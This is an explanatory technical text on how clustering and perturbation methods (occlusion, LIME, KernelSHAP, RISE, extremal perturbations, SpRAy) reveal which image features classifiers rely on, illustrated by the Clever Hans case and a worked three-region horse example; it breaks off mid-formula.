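# Clustering and Perturbing Images to Find Which Features a Neural Network Relies On

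## What it means for an image network to rely on a feature

Clustering and perturbation are two families of methods for finding out why a neural network assigns an image to one class rather than another. Clustering groups pixels or whole images so that a person can spot a property the members of a group share, such as a watermark or a snowy background. Perturbation changes that property and records the effect on the network's output. Researchers need both because a network can be highly accurate on its test images for reasons that cannot be read from the accuracy figure and that may not hold for images from another source.

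### From pixels to class probabilities

An image classifier is a function that takes in an array of numbers and outputs one number per class. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three numbers, for red, green and blue. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) gives the input size of VGG-16, a much-studied network, as 224 by 224 pixels, so each input image consists of about 150,000 numbers. Each output number is a score, or logit, for the amount of evidence for or against one class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. A last step, the softmax, usually turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Training sets the network's internal weights so that these outputs match the labels people have given to a large collection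 of images, often ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in a thousand classes.

Most image networks are either convolutional networks (CNNs) or vision transformers (ViTs). A CNN slides small grids of weights across the image and records how strongly the pixels at each position match each grid's pattern. It stacks many such layers, so that early layers respond to edges and colours in small areas and later layers combine those responses over larger areas. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every list with a weighted mix of all the others, an operation called attention, so distant patches can affect each other from the first layer.

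In both designs, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. The list a layer produces for an image is the image's embedding at that layer. If two images have almost the same embedding at a layer near the output, they get almost the same scores, however different they look to a person.

### Clever Hans and the shortcut

Right answers reached on the wrong basis are usually named after Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof in Berlin in the early 1900s. A commission of thirteen people found no trick in 1904. *Clever Hans* (1911 in English), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that settled the matter. Pfungst held up cards with numerals for the horse to tap. The horse got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of 49 when nobody present could see the card.

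Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when the questioner stepped into view. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the failures. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the questioner's head when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst next gave the cue deliberately. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20.

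*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) connects this experiment to a 2019 image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. Such a tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, collect other cases. One classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them. Another, built to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, relied on markers specific to each hospital, which helped it predict the label because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Networks have also predicted cancer from how particular laboratories stained their samples.

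Ordinary testing misses this because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same coincidence, so the shortcut keeps working until deployment. Delzer and Bender add that networks tend to fit simple features first when several would work, and a watermark or a colour cast is simpler than the shape of a horse. They also show that research communities that seldom cite each other study much the same failure under different names, including spurious correlations, simplicity bias, shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect.

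*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points to evidence of the problem even in foundation models, which are very large networks trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to many tasks. *Model Science* (2025) cites work in which image models trained without labels also grouped pictures by irrelevant features, such as text logos or high-frequency noise.

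### Four claims about a feature

A network relies on a feature if its output depends on that feature. When someone says that a network "uses the snow" to recognise wolves, their evidence may support such dependence, or it may show only that snow is present in the image, that the network encodes it, or that it correlates with the output.

Presence is the weakest of these, and anyone can check it by looking, but it does not show that a network relies on the feature. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) recounts a study in which covering the lung regions of chest X-rays did not affect the performance of certain COVID-19 classifiers. Those classifiers did not need the lungs, although the lungs were in every image and a doctor would naturally assume that they mattered.

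A network encodes a feature if someone can read the feature from the network's internal numbers. The standard check is a probe, a small second classifier trained to predict the feature (snow or no snow) from the embedding. A successful probe shows that the embedding contains the information, but not that later parts of the network use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses this distinction because an embedding can carry information left over from earlier processing. A network can also encode a property only because it is correlated with something else the network does use, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains.

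*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three digits, i, j and k. Its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the middle unit, so the other two don't affect it. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the last unit recovers k perfectly, but setting that unit to zero leaves the output at 9. The output still depends on k through the middle unit. If the middle unit held i + j instead, the last unit would still encode k perfectly, but changing k would never change the output.

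The gap also appears in networks of realistic size. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the internal representation of the language model BERT and measured how much its word predictions worsened. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected the predictions. For images, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work that similarly found that the deeper layers of CNNs contain information about shape that classification does not consistently use.

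Correlation between a feature and the output is closer to reliance, but it misleads more often. For example, a set of photographs might contain 100 wolves, 90 of them with snow, and 100 dogs, 10 of them with snow. A network that uses only head shape labels all 200 correctly. It answers "wolf" for 90% of the photographs with snow and 10% of those without. Its output therefore correlates strongly with snow, even though editing the snow would not change any of its answers.

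To show that a network relies on the snow in a photo of a wolf, you have to change the snow, keep the wolf, and see whether the output changes. Reliance is a matter of degree. It differs from preference, which is about which feature determines the output when two features point to different classes.

### Measuring the effect of a change

Write f(x) for the network's output for one class on the image x, and x′ for the same image after the perturbation. The effect of the perturbation on that image is

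f(x) − f(x′).

If the probability of "wolf" is 0.90 with the snow and 0.60 without it, the effect is the difference, 0.30. A negative effect means the feature lowered the probability of the class. The average effect for a group of images is the mean of these differences.

The measured effect of a perturbation depends on whether f is the score or the probability, because the softmax flattens differences near 0 and 1. For example, with two classes, a perturbation might lower the first class's lead in score over the second by 2. If the lead falls from 6 to 4, the first class's probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. If the lead falls from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, defines f as the score before the softmax. Other work uses the probability, so its figures are not comparable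 with those based on scores.

Many experiments report accuracy over a whole test set. Relative accuracy is the accuracy after the change divided by the accuracy before it, so a network that goes from 80% to 60% has a relative accuracy of 0.75. This makes it possible to compare networks that start from different accuracies. But the measure is coarse, because it registers only the images whose answers switch between right and wrong. For example, Burgert and colleagues sum the softmax outputs of related ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories and count an answer as correct only if its category's total exceeds 0.5. Under that rule, a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 makes a correct answer wrong, but a much larger fall from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't change the accuracy.

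### Attribution maps

Testing a feature requires some idea of which feature to test. An attribution map can supply one. It is an array that gives each pixel or region a score for its contribution to one prediction, and people usually view it as a heatmap over the image. In the simplest version, which Samek and colleagues derive from a linear approximation of the network, a pixel's contribution is the product of two things: how far the pixel differs from some reference value, and how sensitive the output is to it. If either is zero, so is the contribution. Four families of method recur in the literature:

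- Gradients: the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, that is, how fast the score would move if the pixel changed very slightly.
- Integrated gradients: the average of that derivative along a straight line from a reference image (often black) to the real one, times the pixel's difference from the reference.
- Grad-CAM: a coarse map from a late layer of a CNN, which weights each of the layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up and keeps the positive part.
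- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP): a procedure that starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, under rules that keep the total constant.

These methods can give very different answers about the same prediction. In a small example from Sarpong and Commey's survey, a network computes f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) from a single input, x = 1. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 0.993 to 0. The gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, because the curve has flattened out there. Integrated gradients attributes the full 0.993 to x.

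The other example is a function that multiplies its two inputs, evaluated at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients gives each input half the credit. With (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second input. Both answers are valid because they use different references, but heatmaps are seldom labeled with the reference used. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

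Their survey separates attribution from causal effect for this reason. Most attribution methods compute an association relative to a chosen reference, and interpreting this as the effect of an intervention requires further assumptions that authors rarely state. If an attribution map highlights the snow, that is a good reason to edit the snow, but the edit is still needed to measure the snow's effect on the network's output.

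### Grouping pixels and grouping images

"Grouping" can mean grouping pixels within an image or grouping images across a dataset. Researchers join neighbouring pixels into regions and score or remove each region as a unit, because a single pixel out of 50,176 rarely matters by itself and means nothing to a person. To group images, an algorithm clusters those with similar attribution maps or embeddings, and a person then inspects each cluster for something its images share.

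The need for the second operation is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that removing a watermark lowers the probability of the class by 0.45 on images that have one, and that 20% of the class's images do. The other 80% have no watermark to remove, and their effect is zero. The class average is then

0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.09.

If a watermark appears in a fifth of a class's images and shifts the network's output by an average of 0.45 in those images, its average effect over the whole class is 0.09. A feature that appears in every image and shifts each output by 0.09 would have the same average, so this figure doesn't show that the network relies heavily on the watermark for a fifth of the class. If the watermark appeared in only 2% of the images, the average would fall to 0.009, which the side effects of editing could easily obscure. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel out completely.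 Separating the images with the watermark from those without it before averaging gives 0.45 and 0, which makes the dependence clear.

### From group to test

To investigate a suspected shortcut, an analyst therefore starts by clustering the images, looks through each cluster and states a hypothesis, such as "the score for this class depends on the tag in the lower left corner". Because the hypothesis specifies a feature and a predicted result, the analyst can test it by perturbing only that feature and computing the effect within the cluster. The analyst then checks the test itself, which is the easiest part to skip.

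The horse shows what can happen when this step is skipped. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those trials, but in only 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly had not seen the questioner. The horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, counted the doubtful trials as trials without sight. With the two groups combined, Hans was right a little over half the time, so he seemed able to answer without seeing anyone.

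An edit that leaves part of a watermark in place can hide reliance in the same way. An edit can also overstate reliance if it damages the image in other ways. A control edit, which makes a change of similar size and kind but leaves the suspected feature intact, helps guard against this. If removing the watermark lowers the probability by 0.45, and placing an equal patch over empty background lowers it by 0.40, only about 0.05 of the drop can be attributed to the watermark.

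## Grouping pixels into regions and removing them

Researchers can test whether a network relies on a suspected feature, such as a watermark, by editing it out and measuring the effect on the output. If they don't have a feature in mind, they can remove one part of the image after another and see which removals change the output. This produces an attribution map using only perturbations. The main methods, which date from 2013 to 2019, differ in which combinations of parts they remove and in how they turn the resulting outputs into one score per part.

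### From pixels to regions

A single pixel is the smallest part of an image that can be removed, but its neighbours carry nearly the same information. If you blacken one pixel of a horse's eye, the pixels around it still show an eye. Removing many scattered pixels at once causes a different problem. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) warn in *RISE* that masking pixels independently can have adversarial effects, meaning that slight changes in pixel values change the score a lot. When Samek and colleagues removed the 10% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest in a photograph of a dog, the network's score mostly vanished, although the dog looked almost intact.

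Larger units also reduce the number of combinations. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible on/off patterns. A 7 by 7 grid over the same image has 2^49, or about 560 trillion, which is still too many to try them all but few enough to sample usefully.

The simplest regions are square patches. They are the same for every image, and their edges cut through objects. Superpixels instead follow the image, because each one is a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) forms them by running k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on five numbers per pixel: three for colour and two for position. According to *gSLICr* (2015), a fast implementation, SLIC places the centres of K superpixels on a grid whose spacing is

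S = √(N/K)

for an image of N pixels. For 50 superpixels in a 224 by 224 image, S is about 32 pixels. SLIC nudges each centre off any sharp edge and assigns nearby pixels to the closest centre. It then moves each centre to the mean of its pixels and repeats the assignment. A compactness setting determines how much distance in the image counts relative to difference in colour.

Quickshift, the other common choice, starts with every pixel as its own superpixel and joins the closest ones within a given radius (*FuSS*, 2022). The user chooses the radius, and the number of regions depends on the image.

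Both algorithms group pixels by colour and position alone, so a white horse in snow may share a superpixel with the snow. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that image noise, or one object partly covering another, can change the superpixels enough to change which areas an explanation highlights. It therefore lets the user draw regions by hand. This works well for a doctor who wants to test a particular lesion, but the user must know in advance what to outline.

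### A horse in three regions

To compare the methods, suppose an image of a horse has three regions: the head (A), the body (B) and the background (C). The probability of "horse" is 0.9 when A and B are both visible, 0.8 when only one of them is, and 0.1 when neither is. Hiding or showing C makes no difference.

This network relies on the horse and ignores the background, but either the head or the body can nearly replace the other. There are eight ways to show or hide three regions, and an attribution map has to reduce the network's eight outputs to three scores.

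### Sliding a patch across the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced the most direct method, occlusion. They moved a grey square across an image and ran the network at each position. The score for each position is the effect defined earlier, f(x) − f(x′), and the method produces a heatmap of these scores.

One image showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The network classified it as "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but as "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. In another image, the strongest feature map in a late layer responded to the lettering on a car, but the network relied more on a wheel, since the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel.

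Occlusion runs the network once for each position of the patch. Samek and colleagues moved a 32 by 32 pixel patch 16 pixels at a time, which gives 169 positions on a 224 by 224 image. Halving the step roughly quadruples the number of runs. For VGG-16, they could produce 2.4 occlusion maps per second, compared with 204 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

In the three-region image, hiding the head alone leaves the body visible, so the probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.8. Hiding the body alone has the same effect. Occlusion therefore assigns 0.1 each to A and B and 0 to C, although hiding A and B together lowers the probability by 0.8. Treating the map as a measure of reliance would wrongly suggest that the network barely depends on the horse.

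A patch big enough to cover both regions would reveal the full 0.8, but not how it is divided between the head and the body. The results therefore depend on patch size. Small patches understate the importance of any feature that has a backup elsewhere in the image, and large ones make it harder to tell where the important features are.

### LIME: fitting a line to random removals

To detect backups, a method has to remove several regions at once. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, does this at random. Its inputs are an image, a class and a network whose outputs the user can observe. It then works as follows:

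1. Divide the image into d superpixels.
2. Draw a random pattern z of d ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a superpixel and 0 greys it out.
3. Run the network on the resulting image and record the probability of the class.
4. Repeat this N times, and give each pattern a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original image and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear function g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d that minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

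The coefficients w₁ to w_d are the attribution map. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to K regions, selected with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) gives Quickshift as the default for the first step, and *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the other defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. Each explanation requires running the network N times. In 2016, one explanation for Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

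Suppose LIME tries each of the eight patterns of the horse image once, and D² is the number of hidden regions. With σ = 1, the weights for hiding zero, one, two and three regions are 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. The fitted coefficients are then 0.26 for the head, 0.26 for the body and 0 for the background. With a much smaller σ, only the intact image and the single removals carry any weight, and the coefficients for the head and body approach 0.1, the same as for occlusion. With a very large σ, they approach 0.4. For the same network, the head's score can therefore be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, depending on σ.

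Limiting the number of regions to K causes a further problem here. If K is 1, LIME can keep only the head or the body, and since the two are equally important, which one it keeps depends on the random draw. A user who saw only the head highlighted would wrongly infer that the body didn't matter.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits of their method. First, no pattern of visible and hidden superpixels can express that a network labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the sepia tone isn't confined to any particular region. Second, if the network is strongly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no linear function that fits it. In the horse example, the line fitted with equal weights predicts an impossible probability of 1.05 for the intact image. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the line fits the sampled outputs and showing that to the user along with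 the explanation.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's weights are a judgement call. Shapley values replace them with a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its players. The regions are the players, and the payoff f(S) is the network's output when only the regions in the set S are visible. With F as the set of all regions, the score of region i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

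The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the regions in S come before region i. The second is the rise in output when i joins those regions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) uses an equivalent definition that is easier to follow. If the regions are revealed one at a time, the value for region i is the rise in output when i appears, averaged over all possible orders.

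In half of the six orders, the horse's head appears before the body and raises the output from 0.1 to 0.8. In the other half, the body is already visible, and the head raises the output only from 0.8 to 0.9. The head's score is the average of these two increases, 0.7 and 0.1, which is 0.4. The body also gets 0.4, and the background gets 0. The three scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the outputs for the intact image and the fully hidden one.

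Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties:

- Local accuracy: the contributions, plus a baseline, add up to the output for the actual image.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if a network changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the region's score does not fall.

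These properties make the scores well defined, although a later impossibility theorem limits what anyone can infer from them. Samek and colleagues note that one-at-a-time occlusion gives the same scores as Shapley values when the network's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature. The horse network's output is not such a sum, so occlusion gives 0.1 where the Shapley value is 0.4.

The difficulty is cost. Exact Shapley values for 50 superpixels require outputs for 2^50 patterns, about a thousand trillion. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates them with LIME's regression, but uses a different weight for each pattern. If M is the number of regions and s is the number visible, the weight is

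π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions from M. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, which forces the fitted line to match the network exactly on the fully hidden and the intact image. In the horse example, each of the other six patterns has a weight of 1/3, and the regression gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.

LIME gives a perturbed image less weight the further it is from the original, while KernelSHAP gives the most weight to images with almost all or almost none of their regions visible. With 50 regions, the patterns that show only one region have a combined KernelSHAP weight of 1, as do those that hide only one, while the far more numerous patterns that show 25 have a combined weight of only 0.08. Hiding one region measures what it adds when all the others are present, which can differ from its effect when shown alone if regions are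 redundant.

The computation still grows as 2^M + M³ when every pattern is included, so users have to sample patterns. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* found that regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over a sample of orderings. The tests used two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used 3 of 100, so they don't establish how many samples an image network needs.

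### RISE: averaging random masks

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) needs neither superpixels nor a regression. Petsiuk and colleagues start with a 7 by 7 grid and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability. They enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, so that it has no sharp edges, and crop it at a random offset. Multiplying the image by this mask dims some areas to black. They run the network on each masked image and compute, for every pixel λ,

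S(λ) ≈ (1 / (E[M] × N)) × Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ),

where Mᵢ is the i-th of N masks, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M] is the average mask value, here 0.5. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) translates this into words: apart from the effects of smoothing, a pixel's score is the average output over the masks that leave it visible.

Petsiuk and colleagues describe a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

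For the constructed horse, the output with the head visible is 0.8 or 0.9, depending on whether the body is also visible, so the head's score is 0.85. The body has the same score. The background scores 0.65, the average output over all patterns, because showing it doesn't change the output. RISE therefore doesn't give an irrelevant region a score of zero. Only the differences between scores are informative, and here the head and body each score 0.2 more than the background. Rescaling the map before plotting removes the offset, but also any indication of how large the effect was.

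Random sampling adds noise to that difference. In the horse example, the gap of 0.2 between head and background has a standard error of about 0.10 with 100 masks and 0.016 with 4,000. Much of this error arises because the formula divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel. Dividing by the actual number would cut the error with 100 masks to about 0.045.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, which they acknowledge takes a lot of computation. To compare methods, they removed pixels from ImageNet photographs in the order each map ranked them and measured the area under the resulting probability curve. A smaller area means the probability fell faster. For ResNet-50, the areas were 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for a sliding patch. But RISE ran the network 8,000 times per image and LIME only 1,000, so RISE's better result may be partly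 due to the extra runs.

RISE's figure, an average over a whole dataset, had a standard deviation of only 0.0005 over three repetitions. Such an average can vary this little even when individual maps change a good deal, and the same work shows some visibly noisy maps. The method has lasted because it needs only inputs and outputs. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, still includes it for that reason.

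### Searching for the mask

Instead of sampling masks, one can search for the most informative one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, treat the mask as a set of adjustable numbers between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and improve it by gradient descent. In what they call the deletion game, the search minimises

λ × (area removed) + f(masked image),

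where λ sets the price of removing more. The preservation game looks for the smallest area that keeps the score high. Each map took 300 steps for GoogLeNet, an early CNN. Every step needs the gradient of the output, so the method doesn't work on a network that is accessible only through a web service.

The deletion and preservation games give different results when regions are redundant. Suppose the head covers 10% of the horse image, the body 30% and the background 60%, and the search can only keep or remove whole regions. Removing only the head or only the body has little effect, so the deletion game removes both for any λ below 2 and removes nothing for any λ above 2. The preservation game keeps only the head for any λ between 1/3 and 7. Someone who saw only the preservation result might think that the network did not use the body.

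An unrestricted search can also exploit quirks of the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp artefacts to the sky but left the object, a pole, in place. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by optimising a coarse 28 by 28 mask, penalising abrupt changes within it and shifting it slightly at random during the search. They also mainly blurred the masked regions, because replacing them with a constant colour or noise creates sharp contrasts more easily.

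Fong and Vedaldi used the resulting masks to form hypotheses they could check. In an image of the class "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. They blurred each object by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more. They noticed that spoons seemed more common than jars in the ImageNet pictures of that class, which would make the spoon a shortcut. In an image of a truck, another attribution method had highlighted the rear bumper, but perturbing the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

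Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticised the 2017 formula for adding the response, the area and the smoothness of the mask, which have no common unit. Different values of λ give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them. Their replacement, the extremal perturbation, fixes the area in advance and searches for the smooth mask of that area that keeps the class score highest. They repeat the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and report the smallest area whose score reaches a threshold, usually the score of the original image. Each search takes 1,600 steps, for a total of 9,600.

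For the horse, a threshold of 0.8 gives the head alone, which is 10% of the image, and a threshold of 0.9 gives the head and body, which are 40%. The threshold is still easier to interpret than λ, because it sets how much of the output the visible part must reproduce. But the claim that no smaller area would be enough depends on the search having found the best mask, which gradient descent can't guarantee.

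Fong and colleagues also used the series of areas to study how evidence accumulates. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the mask grew towards the chosen area. But part of an image can score higher than the whole, as the best 15% of one porcupine picture did.

### Redundant regions and regions that need each other

A modified version of the horse network shows how much a single score per region leaves out. Its probability is 0.9 when the head and body are both visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The two networks behave in nearly opposite ways when one region is removed, yet some of the methods give them nearly the same scores. The table lists scores in the order head, body, background.

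| Method | Either region is nearly enough | Both regions are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one region at a time | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0 |
| LIME with σ = 1 | 0.26, 0.26, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0 |
| Shapley values and KernelSHAP | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| RISE | 0.85, 0.85, 0.65 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Smallest area that keeps the score at 0.8 or more | Head | Head and body |
| Smallest area whose removal lowers the score to 0.1 | Head and body | Head |

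The Shapley values are identical for the two networks. They divide the total of 0.8 fairly in both cases, which doesn't show whether the regions duplicate or complete each other. RISE also gives the same gap of 0.2 between the head and the background. Occlusion gives the two networks different scores, but it understates the joint effect in the first and double-counts it in the second, where the scores add up to 1.6.

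The missing quantity is the interaction between the two regions, which is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. For the first network this is 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.6, and the negative sign means the regions are redundant. For the second it is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the regions work together. Samek and colleagues describe the Shapley interaction index, which averages this difference over combinations of the other regions, and note that it is usually infeasible to compute for a deep network. But an analyst interested in only two regions can calculate their interaction from four runs, leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

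### Region size, sample count and random seed

The horse example assumes that the regions match the parts of the horse and that every pattern is tested. In practice, an algorithm chooses the regions, and only a random sample of patterns is tested. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how much both choices affect LIME. They trained a ResNet-50 on scanned documents in 16 categories and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. For each way of dividing the page, they repeated LIME with new random patterns and compared the rankings of the regions using rank correlation, where 1 means that every run gave the same order.

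Quickshift, LIME's default, had an average correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.79 for SLIC and 0.975 for a plain 4 by 4 grid. Boxes that the researchers drew around the text with character-recognition software reached 0.93. When they kept those boxes and divided the rest of the page more finely, the correlation fell from 0.88 with a single background region to 0.62 with a 30 by 10 grid. Smaller regions locate a feature more precisely, but each one adds a coefficient to the regression, so a stable ranking requires more samples.

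A repeatable map can still be wrong. Telnoff and colleagues also removed regions in order of importance, as Petsiuk and colleagues did, and separately restored them in that order to see how fast the probability rose. The 4 by 4 grid did worse than Quickshift on removal (0.126 against 0.073, where lower is better) but far better on restoration (0.589 against 0.080, where higher is better). The text boxes were best on both, with 0.031 and 0.764. Each step removes more of the page when regions are coarse than when they are fine, which makes these scores harder to compare.

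The linear fit was often poor too. It accounted for 56% of the variation in the network's output with text boxes, 39% with Quickshift and 22% with SLIC. The sampling may be partly responsible. Telnoff and colleagues made every on/off pattern equally likely, so each region had a 50% chance of being hidden. With 50 regions, nearly every sample hides between 15 and 35 of them, so even the samples with the highest proximity weights are heavily damaged pages. Ribeiro and colleagues also randomized how many regions to hide, so their samples included some lightly damaged images.

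The choice of regions also affected whether LIME could find a shortcut. Many pages in this dataset carry identification codes that help predict the category, a bias that was already known. LIME revealed the network's dependence on these codes when the regions were text boxes, but often obscured it when they were superpixels, which break up the page layout.

Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE all work on vision transformers without modification because they need only the network's outputs, but the choice of regions may need more thought. A transformer that cuts a 224 by 224 image into 16 by 16 pixel patches has 196 of them, and a grid aligned with those patches removes each one completely or not at all. A superpixel with an irregular border, or a RISE mask at a random offset, leaves many patches partly hidden. Petsiuk and colleagues and Telnoff and colleagues measured CNNs, so the 4,000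 to 8,000 masks and the rank correlations may not carry over to transformers. Running the method again with a different seed and comparing the two rankings checks this directly for any network, but doubles the computation.

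## Clustering attribution maps to find a network's prediction strategies

An attribution map explains one prediction, but a shortcut may affect only some of the images in a class. If it affects 2% of them, a person who inspects 50 randomly chosen maps has a 36% chance of missing every affected image. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters similar maps from the same class so that a person can look at a few examples from each cluster. The paper treats each cluster as a prediction strategy, meaning a recurring pattern of evidence behind the same answer. One cluster might contain maps that highlight a horse and its rider, and another, maps that highlight a tag in the corner of the image.

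### Distributing a score over the pixels

SpRAy needs a map for every image, which is practical with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) because it is so much faster than occlusion.

LRP distributes the output score f(x) backwards over the pixels, whose scores R_p obey a conservation rule:

Σ_p R_p = f(x).

On the way down, each neuron j divides its relevance R_j among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each of them contributed to its activation. A neuron i adds up what it receives from all the neurons above it:

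R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j ) R_j.

Here z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, usually the activation of i times the weight of the connection.

For example, suppose a network computes a score of 8 from three pixels through two hidden neurons, A and B. A contributes 6 to the score and B contributes 2. Pixel 1 supplies three quarters of A's activation and pixel 2 supplies the rest, while pixels 2 and 3 each supply half of B's. Pixel 1 therefore gets an attribution of 4.5, pixel 2 gets 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, and pixel 3 gets 1. These attributions add up to the network's score of 8.

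The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute 5 and −4.9, the sum is 0.1, and they receive 50 and −49 times the relevance of the neuron above. The ε-rule reduces this problem by adding a small number to the denominator, which makes conservation only approximate. The αβ-rule instead divides relevance among the positive and negative contributions separately. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the αβ-rule for their neural network, doubling the positive shares and subtracting the negative ones. The same prediction can therefore have several LRP maps, and the clusters may depend on which rule the analyst picks.

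Conservation fixes only a map's total, and many different maps have the same total. Conservation therefore doesn't guarantee that a map is faithful, and faithfulness needs separate tests.

### From maps to clusters

SpRAy then works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP map of the class score for each image.
2. Shrink all maps to the same size by adding up the relevance in each cell of a grid.
3. Build a similarity graph by linking each map to the k maps most like it.
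4. Write the links as a table W, where w_ij is the similarity of maps i and j, and compute the graph's Laplacian, L = D − W. D is a table with each map's total similarity to the others on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of L, sort them from smallest to largest and find the largest gap between neighbours. The number of eigenvalues before the gap is the suggested number of clusters.
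6. Assign the maps to clusters by running k-means on the corresponding eigenvectors, and inspect the clusters.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used a 20 by 20 grid and found much the same clusters with grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50. They set k to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 6 for a class of 300. They gave linked pairs a similarity of 1 and all other pairs a similarity of 0.

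The eigenvalues are easier to understand as costs. Give each map i a number v_i, so that the squares of all the numbers add up to 1. The cost of this assignment is

Σ_{i<j} w_ij (v_i − v_j)²,

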